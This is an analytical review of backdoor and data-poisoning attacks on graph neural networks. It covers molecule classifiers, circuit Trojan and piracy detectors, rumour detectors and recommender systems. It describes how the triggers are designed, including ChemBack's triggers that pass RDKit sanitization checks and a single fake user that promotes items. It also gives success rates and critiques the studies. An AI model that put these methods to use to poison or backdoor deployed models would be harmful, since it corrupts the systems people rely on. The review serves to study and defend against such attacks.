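An adaptive trigger doesn't need a trained generator. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* presents its own attack, ABARC, which changes only node features when the target is a whole graph. The attacker picks 20% of the graph's nodes at random, so the trigger grows with the host and its share under a mean readout stays the same. All the chosen nodes then receive the same feature values. For each feature, the attacker starts from the average over the graph and raises it as far as three constraints allow:

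- The cosine similarity between the graph's old and new features must stay above a threshold.
- The new value must lie between the lowest and highest values already present.
- The value must be of the right type, such as a whole number for an atomic number.

In the paper's example, a molecule has ten atoms, each with an atomic number, a valence and two coordinates. The attacker changes the values for two atoms to (6, 1, 15.64, 9.03), and the resulting similarity is 0.703, just above the threshold of 0.7. Both atoms now have the same coordinates, so a trigger can meet all three constraints and still describe an impossible molecule.

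With access to 1% of the data, ABARC had an ASR of 96.4% to 100% on AIDS, PROTEINS and Fingerprint (a dataset of fingerprint shapes), and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.64 points. These tests used a similarity threshold of only 0.5. The ASR fell noticeably at higher thresholds, up to 0.99, so some of the attack's success depends on a loose constraint.

In the node version of ABARC, the attacker uses an explanation tool to find the 30% of a node's features that matter most for its label and sets them all to one value. Neighbours would dilute this change, so the attacker also deletes the node's edges to neighbours with dissimilar features. The node version therefore assumes more access than UGBA, which only adds nodes and edges. Its ASR was 95.9% to 100% on two citation networks and the image network Flickr.

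### Does careful placement help?

GTA looks for the least disruptive place for the trigger, and ABARC picks nodes at random. Xu and colleagues instead use GNNExplainer, which searches for a small subgraph and a few features that account for most of a model's prediction. The attacker trains a clean model, runs GNNExplainer on each graph to be poisoned, and uses the output to give every node an importance value. The attacker then rewires the t least important nodes to match the trigger. This took 0.65 seconds per graph on a laptop processor for the molecules in Mutagenicity.

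They favor the least important nodes partly because a trigger that overwrites the part of a graph that shows its class makes it harder for the model to tell the classes apart, and may also make the trigger harder to learn. The results only weakly support this. The ASR was about the same as with random placement or slightly higher. Clean accuracy dropped less in three of the four combinations of dataset and model, but the difference was substantial only for GIN on the Facebook data, where accuracy fell by 0.5 points instead of 3.9. That test set has about 330 graphs, so the difference amounts to about 11 graphs. The largest gain in ASR, also on Facebook, amounts to about nine.

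*Motif-Backdoor* (2022) focuses more on choosing the trigger pattern. A motif is a small subgraph, such as a triangle or a square, that recurs in a network more often than expected by chance. The attacker counts how often different motifs appear in the available graphs and uses the counts to pick a trigger, without training a generator or querying the victim's model. Patterns that were rare in the data made better triggers.

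A trigger pattern predicts the target label better when few other graphs contain it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 graphs in two equal classes, and the attacker adds a pattern to 50 graphs and gives them the target label. If the pattern already occurs in 200 other graphs, 100 from each class, then 150 of the 250 graphs with the pattern have the target label. That is only 60%, so the pattern is a weak predictor of the label. If it already occurs in only four graphs, two from each class, the share is 52 out of 54, or 96%, and a classifier can rely on it. However, a rare pattern is also easier for a defender to find.

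Yang and colleagues report that *Motif-Backdoor* combines a score for each node's importance with a score for the subgraph and puts the motif where the values are highest. This is nearly the opposite of what Xu and colleagues recommend. The two findings may not conflict, because a motif of a few nodes overwrites much less of the graph than a trigger with a fifth of the graph's nodes, but they don't give a general rule for placement.

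Random placement is therefore hard to beat. ABARC uses it and succeeds at least 96% of the time, and Khan and colleagues found that the point of attachment hardly affected the ASR of their injected triggers. The main exception is the Twitter data of Zhang and colleagues, where a dense trigger failed in places that were already dense, but an attacker can avoid such places without an explanation tool.

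### Why a truthful label weakens the trigger

In a clean-label attack, the attacker inserts the trigger only in training graphs that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. After training, the attacker inserts the trigger in graphs from other classes, as in other backdoor attacks. The attacker needs no control over the labels, and a defender who inspects a poisoned graph won't find a wrong label that reveals the attack.

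According to *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Xu and Picek made the first clean-label backdoor attack on graph classification in 2022. They inserted random subgraphs into graphs of the target class. A model has difficulty learning to rely on these subgraphs because the original graphs already contain everything it needs to label them correctly. Training changes a model in proportion to its errors, so a graph it already classifies correctly and with confidence changes it very little.

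With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example whose labelled class has probability p adds −ln p to the loss, and the gradient with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p. For a correctly labelled graph from the target class with p = 0.98, that size is 0.02. A graph from another class that the attacker has falsely labelled might have p = 0.02 for that label, which gives a gradient of size 0.98, 49 times as large. The model can lower its loss on the falsely labelled graph only by using the trigger or memorising the graph, whereas using the trigger would barely lower its loss on the correctly labelled one.

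In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (due to appear in February 2027), Zhang, Ma and Dai tested existing attacks without false labels by poisoning only nodes that already belonged to the target class in Pubmed, a citation network. With 100 poisoned nodes, the ASR was 22.2% for random subgraphs, 38.4% for GTA and 71.1% for UGBA. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes raised none of these by even one percentage point, so an attacker can't make up for truthful labels by poisoning more nodes. In Cora, predictions on poisoned nodes depended mostly on the original neighbours. Among the three nodes that GNNExplainer identified as most important to each prediction, trigger nodes made up 12% for random subgraphs, 21% for GTA and 42% for UGBA.

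One remedy is to poison hard examples, meaning members of the target class that a clean model finds difficult. Zhang, Ma and Dai score each candidate v with a clean model's probabilities, where $y_t$ is the target class:

$$U(v) = \big(1 - p(y_t \mid v)\big) - \sum_{j} p(y_j \mid v) \ln p(y_j \mid v)$$

The first term is large if the model considers the correct class unlikely, and the second is large if the model is undecided. With two classes the scores work out as follows:

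| Probability of the correct class | Pull on the model | Score U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.14 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.08 |

The score peaks at a probability of about 0.27, so the attacker prefers examples that the clean model misclassifies with less than full confidence. The features of these examples are poor evidence for the target class, and a trigger that appears in all of them is a more reliable clue.

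Xia and colleagues use a simpler rule for choosing nodes. They favour target-class nodes with the lowest confidence, but penalise those with many edges because changes there would affect more neighbours. Their trigger is a fixed set of values for the most important features. They optimise these values to make a surrogate model more confident in the target class. On Pubmed they reached an ASR of 96.9% with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They tested the attack only on node classification.

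Zhang, Ma and Dai add a second remedy, which penalises triggers that the model ignores. They measure a node's importance $S_j$ by how much the score of the target class changes when the node's features change slightly. For a whole graph G with trigger g, the penalty is

$$\max\Big(0,\ T - \Big(\sum_{j \in g} S_j - \sum_{j \in G \setminus g} S_j\Big)\Big)$$

The penalty is zero only if the trigger's total importance exceeds that of all other nodes by at least the margin T. Suppose T is 5, three trigger nodes have an importance of 2 each, and 30 other nodes have 0.1 each. The difference is 6 − 3 = 3, so the penalty is 2. With 300 other nodes instead of 30, the trigger nodes would need almost 12 each to avoid a penalty. The size of the host graph therefore matters here too, even though the formula contains no readout.

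On Pubmed nodes, the full BA-Logic attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.8% against a GCN, while UGBA reached 71.2% under the same restriction. When Zhang, Ma and Dai chose the poisoned nodes at random, the ASR was lower and varied more between runs. Removing the importance penalty lowered the ASR more than random selection did.

BA-Logic was designed for nodes, but Zhang, Ma and Dai also tested it on whole graphs from MUTAG, NCI1 and PROTEINS, adding a pooling layer to the models. Averaged over a GCN, GIN and GAT, it had a higher ASR than three earlier attacks on graph classification. They explain how the trigger replaces nodes and how the penalty works in this version, but not how the attacker ranks whole graphs by difficulty. The evidence that hard examples help therefore comes mainly from nodes. The argument should also apply to whole graphs, because the loss treats a graph's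 label in the same way as a node's.

### An ordinary atom as trigger

A semantic backdoor uses something that occurs naturally in the data as its trigger. *A semantic backdoor attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023) uses a type of node, such as bromine atoms in molecules, to attack whole-graph classification. The attacker doesn't have to alter anything at test time, because the backdoored model gives the target label to any molecule that contains bromine.

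*A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* combines this idea with correct labels in an attack called SCLBA. In the training graphs outside the target class, the attacker scores each node's importance by degree centrality, which measures how many of the other nodes it is linked to, and uses the overall scores to choose one node type as the trigger. The attacker then replaces t random nodes with nodes of this type in a small share of the target-class graphs, leaving the edges and labels unchanged. A model trained on these graphs associates the node type with the target class.

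The ASR was about 99% on five datasets with a poisoning rate below 3%, and clean accuracy stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model. All the experiments were on graph classification with GCNs. Random subgraphs performed poorly under truthful labels, and the researchers attribute the difference to features. A random subgraph changes only edges, whereas a node type is part of the input that a GCN multiplies by its weights in the first layer. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the 22.2% for random subgraphs comes from a node-classification experiment.

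A natural trigger, unlike an artificial one, is a node type that some graphs outside the target class already contain. If those graphs are in the training data, the model learns from their true labels that the type does not indicate the target class, as in the count of common and rare patterns above. If they appear after training, the backdoored model may misclassify them. For example, if 10% of the clean graphs in other classes contained bromine, an ASR of 99% on all bromine-containing graphs would mean errors on nearly all of that 10%. The small loss of clean accuracy therefore suggests that the chosen types were rare outside the target class, or that the model responds to how many such nodes a graph has. The attacker can also swap any atom for another, which may produce a molecule that could not exist.

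### Pre-trained models

A graph foundation model is a GNN that a developer pre-trains on a large collection of graphs and others adapt to their own tasks. GTA's setting is an early version of this. Xi and colleagues included in their tests a public model that another research group had pre-trained on 456,000 molecules from the ChEMBL database. They modified its parameters, then adapted it to the AIDS and Toxicant datasets, so the tests on this model cover only whole-graph classification.

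With 1% of the downstream data, GTA had an ASR of 99.0% on AIDS and 96.4% on Toxicant. With only 0.2% of the data on Toxicant, about 21 molecules, its ASR was still 92.5%, while the two fixed triggers stayed below 79%. By default the victim retrained the entire model as well as the classifier, and the backdoor survived this ordinary fine-tuning.

Xi and colleagues suggest that the public model was slightly more vulnerable than the models they had pre-trained themselves, perhaps because it transfers better to new tasks. It was more vulnerable to the fixed triggers, but the results for GTA were mixed. At 1% of the data, GTA's ASR on the public model was one point higher for AIDS but 3.4 points lower for Toxicant.

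Many foundation models learn without labels, so an attacker who poisons their training data has no labels to falsify. In contrastive learning, training produces two altered copies of each graph, for instance by deleting random edges, and teaches the model to give a node similar vectors in both. Yang and colleagues describe GCBA, a 2023 attack that uses this procedure to plant a backdoor. The attacker links triggers to some nodes of the target class. When the random deletions cut a node off from its trigger in one copy but not the other, training pulls the node's two vectors together, so the trigger comes to produce a vector typical of the target class.

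In a second version of GCBA, the attacker fine-tunes an already trained model with two losses similar to GTA's. One keeps the vectors of clean nodes in place, and the other moves the vectors of triggered nodes towards the target class. Yang and colleagues list GCBA as an attack on nodes only. A whole-graph version of the first method would insert the trigger in graphs of the target class and rely on altered copies that lose it. To produce such copies, random deletions would have to remove all or most of the trigger, which is less likely than cutting the single link that joins it to a node.

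## Triggers in molecules, circuits and rumour cascades

A whole-graph classifier accepts any table of edges and features, and most of the attacks above edit those tables directly. But not every table describes a valid molecule, circuit or online conversation. If an edit makes the graph invalid, other software may reject it before it reaches the classifier, or the attacker may have no way to produce it.

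### A carbon atom with five bonds

Heptane is a chain of seven carbon atoms. Molecular datasets often omit hydrogen atoms, which leaves a graph with seven nodes and six edges. Suppose an attacker uses a replacement trigger that links four randomly chosen atoms to each other, and the four are atoms 1, 3, 5 and 7. No two of these are neighbours, so the trigger deletes no bonds and adds six. Atoms 1 and 7 each keep one bond and gain three, for a total of four. Atoms 3 and 5 each keep two and gain three, for a total of five, but carbon normally forms at most four.

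A sparser trigger helps only a little. At a density of 0.8, which Zhang and colleagues use by default, a random trigger on these four atoms would still leave at least one carbon with five bonds about 70% of the time.

Chemistry software routinely catches this error. Many programs store a molecule as a line of text in SMILES notation, in which heptane is CCCCCCC. If a string gives an oxygen atom three bonds, the open-source toolkit RDKit reports that the valence is greater than permitted and returns no molecule. Carbon atoms can also fail this check. When a user asked on RDKit's mailing list why a molecule had failed, Paolo T. (2018), in *Problem getting valence*, pointed to a carbon with five valences.

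This checking step, which chemists call sanitization, is optional. *Sanitization options and molecule parsing* (2025) shows how to switch it off, and an experiment that loads molecules as ready-made edge lists never runs it.

### Two checks before training

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, measured how such checks affect existing attacks. Each submitted record contains a string, a graph and a label. Their protocol, ChemGuard, admits the record if the toolkit can sanitize the string and if the graph rebuilt from the string has the same atoms, bonds and bond types as the submitted one. Without the second check, an attacker could submit heptane's valid string with the impossible graph.

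The checks apply again at test time, and a rejected molecule counts as a failed attack:

$$\text{ASR} = q \cdot r$$

Here q is the share of triggered test molecules that pass the checks, and r is the share of passing molecules that the model assigns to the target class. If only 20% pass, the attack success rate (ASR) can't exceed 20%, even if r is 100%.

Rejections also reduce the poisoning. If an attacker tries to poison a share α of the training set and the checks admit a share $q_p$ of the attempts and all clean molecules, the poisoned share becomes

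$$\frac{\alpha\, q_p}{1 - \alpha + \alpha\, q_p}$$

With α at 10% and $q_p$ at 8%, it falls to 0.9%.

The main tests used four datasets. BBBP (2,039 molecules) records whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier, and BACE (1,513) whether it inhibits a particular enzyme. SIDER (1,427) covers 27 groups of side effects, and Tox21 (7,831) covers 12 toxicity tests. The victim was a two-layer GCN with a mean readout, and the attacker tried to poison 10% of the data. To give the earlier attacks a fair chance, Nguyen and colleagues added a program that looks for atoms with a free bond and tries to make each edit valid. The table gives the ASR without and with the checks. DPGBA is a 2024 attack that keeps its triggers close to the distribution of the real data, and ChemBack is Nguyen and colleagues' new attack.

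| Attack | BBBP | BACE | SIDER | Tox21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 73% → 54% | 48% → 27% | 66% → 50% | 43% → 17% |
| Motif-Backdoor | 72% → 46% | 83% → 13% | 83% → 51% | 96% → 25% |
| UGBA | 61% → 48% | 67% → 15% | 86% → 53% | 97% → 23% |
| DPGBA | 69% → 53% | 56% → 16% | 50% → 45% | 53% → 18% |
| ChemBack | 69% → 69% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 82% → 82% |

Only 5% to 17% of the earlier attacks' poisoned molecules passed the checks on the first three datasets, and 24% to 26% passed on Tox21. The same pattern appeared on one task from each of two larger collections, PCBA (437,929 molecules) and MUV (93,087). The earlier attacks fell from 87–100% to 50–67% on PCBA and from 74–97% to 20–51% on MUV.

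These results hold up less well on other GNN designs. An appendix repeats the four main tests on four other designs, and two of the earlier attacks still mostly work. With the checks in place, UGBA had an ASR of 93% to 96% on BACE and about 95% on Tox21 for all four models. Motif-Backdoor also reached about 95% on Tox21, and 87% to 90% on SIDER, but stayed below 10% on BACE.

The checks run before the model, so the same molecules should pass whichever model follows. An attack success rate of 95% on Tox21 therefore means that at least 95% of UGBA's triggered test molecules passed, yet only 24% of its poisoned training molecules did. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain this gap. They split Tox21 at random, so the training and test sets should be similar.

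The results for GROVER, a large pre-trained model, are also odd. On BACE, with the checks in place, the ASRs of the four earlier attacks are within 0.05 percentage points of those for the small GCN, a smaller difference than changing one prediction would make. There is therefore good evidence that routine checks catch the invalid molecules that older attacks produce, but the measurements of how much protection this gives are doubtful.

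### A trigger that chemistry allows

ChemBack builds its trigger to pass the checks:

1. The attacker collects motifs, small substructures that can take another bond, from the available molecules.
2. The attacker joins a motif to a host molecule by a single bond, which takes the place of a hydrogen atom on each side, and discards the result if it fails either check.
3. Among the combinations that pass, the attacker prefers those that resemble molecules of the target class, and settles on one motif or a small family of them.
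4. The attacker poisons training molecules from other classes with this trigger and false labels, and reuses it at test time.

In heptane, an inner carbon has two carbon neighbours and two hydrogens. If a motif replaces one hydrogen, the carbon still has four bonds.

A plausible fragment can still produce an implausible molecule if it is attached to the wrong atom. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) attacked models that generate molecules, using a single fluorine atom as the trigger, and reached an attack success rate of 78%. The attack added the atom at a fixed position without checking whether its neighbour had a free bond.

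To measure resemblance, ChemBack converts each molecule into a fingerprint of 2,048 yes-or-no entries that record which small groups of atoms it contains. For two fingerprints u and v, the Tanimoto similarity is the number of entries they share divided by the number that at least one of them has:

$$\text{Tan}(u, v) = \frac{|u \wedge v|}{|u \vee v|}$$

If one molecule has 40 entries, another has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. The attacker compares each candidate with the most similar molecule of the target class, and needs no surrogate model to do this.

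All of ChemBack's poisoned molecules pass the checks because the attacker submits only those that do, so its attack success rate is more informative. That rate was 92% on PCBA, 93% on MUV, and between 79% and 99% on GROVER. On BBBP it stayed at 69% to 71% when Nguyen and colleagues replaced RDKit with two other toolkits. Clean accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point on BACE, 0.9 on Tox21 and 2.5 on SIDER, but by 5.3 on BBBP, a drop that a careful user might notice.

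Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often an unpoisoned model assigns the target class to triggered molecules. This control matters especially because the attacker picks triggers that make a molecule look like the target class. When they dropped the similarity ranking, the attack success rate fell by less than one point on every dataset, so resemblance probably isn't the main cause of success. The ranking mostly helped hide the poisoned molecules from a defence that removes outliers. On BBBP, which has only two classes, ordinary errors could still explain a good part of the 69% success rate.

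Whether the trigger would work outside the dataset depends on what the attacker has to produce. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a retailer that uses a model trained on suppliers' data to screen cosmetic ingredients for skin irritation. A dishonest supplier could easily add false records to the training data, but at test time it would need a compound that contains the motif. A molecule can pass every RDKit check and still be impractical to make.

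Adding the motif could also change the property being predicted. A compound that crosses the blood–brain barrier may no longer do so with an extra group attached, in which case the "false" prediction is correct. Only a laboratory test of the altered molecule would confirm its label.

### Circuits that must still work

Chip designers have reason to check the parts of their designs that they buy from other companies. One graph-based tool, GNN4TJ, checks a circuit for hardware Trojans, which are malicious additions that leak data or disrupt the chip. Another, GNN4IP, compares two circuits to determine whether one is a pirated copy of the other.

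Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2023) attacked both tools in *PoisonedGNN*. They first applied the random trigger of Zhang and colleagues to a small standard circuit, which made the circuit invalid. Random edges can, for example, make two gates drive the same wire, which design rules forbid.

One trigger for circuits is a chain of operations that cancel out. Each step flips every bit of a signal, so an even number of steps restores it. For example, 00000101 becomes 11111010 and then 00000101 again. The circuit works as before, but its graph has a long new chain near the output. Adding and subtracting a constant would also cancel out, but in one example this changed only one bit in eight, whereas flipping changes all of them. This matters because engineers treat signals that rarely change as suspicious.

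The attacker is the company that trains the model, so it can alter any number of training circuits. An accomplice who sells an infected design or has copied someone else's design adds the chain to it before the check.

In piracy detection, the average attack success rate rose from 75% with triggers of 2% of the circuit's nodes to 93% with triggers of 20%. With the larger trigger and 20% of the training data poisoned, the attack always succeeded, and accuracy on clean pairs stayed at 100%. But the dataset's 2,701 pairs are all the possible pairs of just 74 circuits, which are variants of only three designs. If Alrahis and colleagues split the pairs into training and test sets at random, nearly every circuit in the test pairs also appeared in training.

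The Trojan results are weaker. The average ASR was 83% with triggers of 20% and 100% with triggers of 30%, but the three test sets contain five, five and eight circuits. With the smaller trigger, average accuracy on clean circuits was only 57%, compared with 80% to 87.5% for the unpoisoned models, so a customer who tested the poisoned model would probably reject it.

A high ASR is also uninformative if the model rarely predicts a Trojan. When Alrahis and colleagues tried a defence that gives the model small samples of each circuit, the model classified everything as harmless, so the ASR was 100%. Accuracy on clean circuits was 20% or less.

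This trigger is nonetheless the most realistic in this section, because a vendor writes the whole design and can add working code to it. The software that turns the code into a physical layout then removes the chain as redundant, so the finished chip has no trace of it. Alrahis and colleagues acknowledge that the buyer can therefore easily counter the attack by running that software first and checking the simplified circuit.

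Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao (2026) object in *GRAFT* that a long chain of identical flips is conspicuous. They instead use multiplexers, which pass on one of two inputs, and connect both inputs to the same signal. Their ASR on the same piracy data was close to 100%. The simplifying software would probably remove these multiplexers too, since they have no effect on the signal.

### Replies that anyone can post

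Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors*, attacked detectors that read a post together with the tree of replies below it. Such a detector decides whether the post is a rumour and, in some datasets, whether the rumour is true, false or unverified. The attacker can't rewire the existing reply tree, because users can't edit other people's posts or make an old reply answer a different one. *Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection* criticises earlier attacks on such detectors for assuming that user data can be modified.

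Jin and colleagues therefore build their trigger only from new replies, each attached to a different existing post. A small network generates each reply's features from those of the post it answers, with a similarity penalty like UGBA's. The attacker poisons 5% of the training trees outside the target class. The number of added replies is 10% of the tree's posts in training and 20% at test time.

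On a GCN, the attack success rate was 100% on Twitter16 (818 trees), 99.9% on Twitter15 (1,490) and 99.3% on Pheme (6,425), and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. The rate was also above 99% on two specialised rumour detectors, but only 68% on Twitter16 for GAT, whose attention mechanism can give the added replies less weight. The random subgraphs of Zhang and colleagues reached at most 2%. GTA reached about 96%, but it adds edges that no reply could create.

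Picking random posts to answer lowered the ASR by only 0.4 to 4.5 points. The generated features mattered much more, as the ASR fell below 2% when Jin and colleagues replaced them with the features of other posts in the same tree.

It is uncertain whether the attack would work on a real platform. Anyone with enough accounts can post the replies, although an average Twitter16 tree, with 251 posts, would need about 50 replies. But the generator produces lists of numbers, and an attacker has to post text. Nobody has shown that sentences with those features exist, and Jin and colleagues leave coherent text to future work. Language models might help, since *SINCon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which they write malicious replies to mislead rumour detectors.

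It is also unclear how much of the attack's success is due to the backdoor. Jin and colleagues train the generator to fool a surrogate that has seen only clean data, so its replies may also fool an unpoisoned detector. The researchers don't report how often this happens.

### Reading attack rates from unconstrained benchmarks

An experiment that accepts every edited graph in effect sets q to 1 and measures only r. For example, the ASRs that Wang and colleagues report for rewired molecules measure how the classifier responds to altered tables. The rate in a working system could be far lower, and how much lower depends on the field. Random rewiring ruins most circuits and many molecules, but an attacker can always add replies or accounts to a rumour cascade.

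But a low rate after the checks doesn't show that the classifier is safe. On BACE and SIDER, ChemBack did better under the checks than any of the earlier attacks did without them. An attacker who knows the rules can design an attack that passes them, so the drop for GTA or UGBA mostly measures how poorly those attacks follow the rules of chemistry.

A trigger's node features need to be checked for realism as much as its edges. The edges in ABARC and the rumour attack are possible, but the nodes are doubtful because ABARC's atoms have identical coordinates and the rumour attack's feature vectors have no corresponding text. A fairer test would require the attacker to write the trigger in the original format, such as a SMILES string, circuit code or a written reply, and then use the system's own software to convert it into a graph.

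## One fake user as trigger in a user-item graph

Any user of an online shop can buy any item, so an attacker who registers a fake user and links it to some items always produces a valid user-item graph. Molecular graphs are more constrained, since a carbon atom cannot have five bonds, for example. The attack is difficult because the target item has to rank above items that the target user already likes.

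Li and colleagues brought the graph trigger to this setting with SNT-BA, short for single-node trigger backdoor attack. The whole trigger is one fake user with links to 20 target items. (They present SNT-BA as the first backdoor attack on graph recommenders, although an earlier attack on federated recommenders may have a better claim.)

### Competing for ten places

Suppose a shop shows each user ten items. A target item s enters user u's list only if it scores higher than c, the tenth-best of the other items. If the trigger changes the user's vector by $\Delta e_u$ and the target item's vector by $\Delta e_s$, and leaves c alone, the target's lead over c changes by

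$$\Delta e_u^T (e_s - e_c) + (e_u + \Delta e_u)^T \Delta e_s$$

Suppose the user's vector is (1, 0), the target item's is (0.6, 0.1) and the rival item's is (0.9, 0.1), so the target scores 0.6 and the rival 0.9. Doubling the user's vector would double both scores and widen the gap from 0.3 to 0.6. If the trigger instead adds (0.4, 0) to the target item's vector, the target scores 1.0 and ranks above the rival, which still scores 0.9.

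The attacker therefore does better to move the item's vector than the user's. A fake user can do this because its edges go directly to items, and the attacker can link it to the target items without linking it to competing ones. However, the recommender uses the same item vector for every user, so the target item may also rise in the lists of users the attacker has no interest in.

### From 20 items to one user vector

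The attacker picks a group of target users T and a set of candidate items P that compete for their attention. Li and colleagues don't explain how they form these sets, but they plot the item vectors in ten numbered clusters, which suggests that they grouped similar items. The target items S are a subset of P. The attacker seems to pick a new S in each round of training, so that the trigger will later work for any candidates they want to promote.

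To create the fake user, the attacker averages the vectors of the target items and passes the result $f_{s^*}$ through a two-layer network:

$$f_{u^*} = \sigma(f_{s^*} W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2$$

The attacker gives the fake user the vector $f_{u^*}$ and links it to every target item. LightGCN then runs its usual message passing. The average summarizes the target items well if they resemble each other. For two items at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which describes neither item well.

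The generator and the recommender train together under one loss, $L = \alpha L_{trigger} + \beta L_{limit} + \gamma L_{rec}$, and all three terms have the form of the BPR loss. With s for a target item, p for another candidate and n for an item outside the candidate set, the two new terms are, apart from the usual penalty on large parameters,

$$L_{trigger} = -\sum_{t,s,p} \ln \sigma(\hat{y}_{ts} - \hat{y}_{tp}), \qquad L_{limit} = -\sum_{t,p,n} \ln \sigma(\hat{y}_{tp} - \hat{y}_{tn})$$

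Suppose the target users are hikers, the candidates are all the shop's camping gear, and the target items are one seller's tents. $L_{trigger}$ trains the model to rank these tents above other camping gear for hikers once the fake user is in the graph. $L_{rec}$ is the ordinary BPR loss over all users and keeps the recommendations useful.

Training can reduce $L_{trigger}$ by ranking the tents higher or by ranking all the other camping gear lower. The second would show hikers less camping gear even before the attack. $L_{limit}$ prevents this by rewarding the model for keeping camping gear above kitchenware.

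For example, suppose a hiker's scores are 1.0 for a target tent, 1.2 for a rival stove and 0.9 for a frying pan. The tent and stove add 0.80 to $L_{trigger}$, and the stove and pan add 0.55 to $L_{limit}$, for a total of 1.35 if the weights are equal. Lowering the stove to 0.8 reduces the first term to 0.60 but raises the second to 0.74, so the total barely changes. Raising the tent to 1.4 instead also reduces the first term to 0.60 but leaves the second at 0.55, so the total falls to 1.15.

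Before inserting the trigger, Li and colleagues measured how much exposure the backdoored model gave the candidate items. Without $L_{limit}$, exposure was 22% to 49% lower than in a clean model. With $L_{limit}$, it was 5% to 8% lower on three datasets and 16% lower on Yelp.

### How much one user can move an item

Under LightGCN's degree-based weights, a fake user with 20 interactions, one of them with an item that already had 100, has a weight of 1/√(20 × 101), or about 0.022, for that item. A real user with 34 interactions, the average on Gowalla, has a weight of about 0.017. The fake user therefore counts for slightly more than one average user among the item's 100 real ones.

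With three layers, an item's final vector is the average of four vectors, and the fake user directly affects only one of them. The item's final vector therefore moves by 0.0056 times the fake user's vector. Longer routes through the graph add about 4% to this shift if the target items share no real buyers. Li and colleagues add the layers instead of averaging them, which multiplies all scores by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking.

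The fake user's vector needs a length of 54 to close the gap of 0.3 for a target user whose vector has length 1, even if both vectors point in the same direction. If they are 60 degrees apart, the required length doubles. In the next table, the number of links and the popularity of the items vary.

| Items linked to the fake user | Earlier interactions per item | Weight of the edge | Vector length needed |
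|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.100 | 12 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.067 | 18 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.022 | 54 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.007 | 170 |

Unpopular items are thus much easier to promote, and each further link weakens all the others.

These lengths are invented, but they point to a possible weakness. If real users' vectors have a length of about 1, a platform could find the fake user by sorting all users by vector length. Li and colleagues don't report the length of their fake user's vector. The penalty in their losses applies to the recommender's parameters, not the generator's output, and they describe no other limit on the vector's length. Joint training could reduce the necessary length by placing the candidate items just below the top of the target users' lists, where a small increase in score is enough to move them up.

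In a user-item graph, the fake user is two steps away from people who have bought a target item and at least four steps from everyone else, which is too far for three layers to reach. For a target user who has never bought a target item, nearly all of the effect must therefore come from the change in the item. This raises a question about Li and colleagues' argument that the trigger affects the target users and the target items together, through what they call "latent edges".

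### Reach and coverage

Li and colleagues tested SNT-BA on four datasets, using 80% of the interactions for training and 20% for testing. AutoAttack was the strongest of the five shilling attacks in the comparison. GSPAttack, which generates fake users with two competing networks, came second and reached 63% to 75% of the target users.

| Dataset | Users | Items | SNT-BA: target users reached | SNT-BA: top-ten places filled | AutoAttack: target users reached | AutoAttack: top-ten places filled |
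|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (local businesses) | 31,831 | 40,841 | 100% | 71% | 81% | 56% |
| Gowalla (check-ins) | 29,858 | 40,981 | 99% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| Amazon (books) | 52,643 | 91,599 | 99% | 87% | 82% | 64% |
| MovieLens (films) | 20,982 | 16,482 | 100% | 89% | 85% | 65% |

"Reached" probably means more than having target items in the top ten, which is how Li and colleagues describe it in the results section. One of the weaker baselines reached 42% of the target users on Gowalla, but target items filled 53% of the places on average across all target users. If the other 58% had seen no target items, that average could not have exceeded 42%. The abstract refers to an exposure of at least 50% for 99% of the target users. All the figures in the table are possible if a user counts as reached only when target items fill at least half of the list.

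The attacker had 20 target items competing for ten places, so at least half of them were missing from every list. An average target item appeared in the top ten of 36% of the target users on Yelp and 46% on Gowalla. The rates for individual items could differ widely, as the same ten items may have appeared every time. A seller with one product would want to know how often that product appears, but Li and colleagues didn't vary the number of target items. The edge weights suggest that promoting a single item would be easier.

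They also don't report how often the target items appeared for users outside the target group. This matters because the attack is meant to be selective, but a target item's new vector affects its score for every user.

### What other recommendations lose

Li and colleagues summarise the damage as a drop of at most about 5% in the hit rate, their measure of recommendation quality. The table gives the hit rate for a clean model and for the backdoored model before and after they added the fake user.

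| Dataset | Clean model | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | Total fall in points | Total fall relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 34.1% | 33.7% | 32.5% | 1.7 | 4.9% |
| Gowalla | 53.2% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 3.3 | 6.1% |
| Amazon | 20.1% | 18.5% | 17.1% | 3.0 | 15.1% |
| MovieLens | 76.1% | 74.8% | 73.2% | 2.8 | 3.7% |

The 5% limit holds on all four datasets only in percentage points. In relative terms, the system loses 15% of its hits on Amazon, still much less than under AutoAttack, which caused relative losses of 26% to 31%.

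Except on Yelp, about half of the damage occurs before the trigger is in the graph. Li and colleagues report this earlier loss in a separate table as a "decline rate", but the entries mix two measures. The entries for Gowalla (0.0165) and MovieLens (0.0121) are differences between the clean and backdoored models' hit rates, while the entry for Amazon (0.0789) is the drop as a fraction of the clean model's hit rate. The Yelp entry (0.0394) matches neither measure, because the hit rate there fell by 0.4 points, or 1.2%. On Amazon, the backdoored model gets 8% fewer hits, which might look suspicious to a platform that compares it with last month's model.

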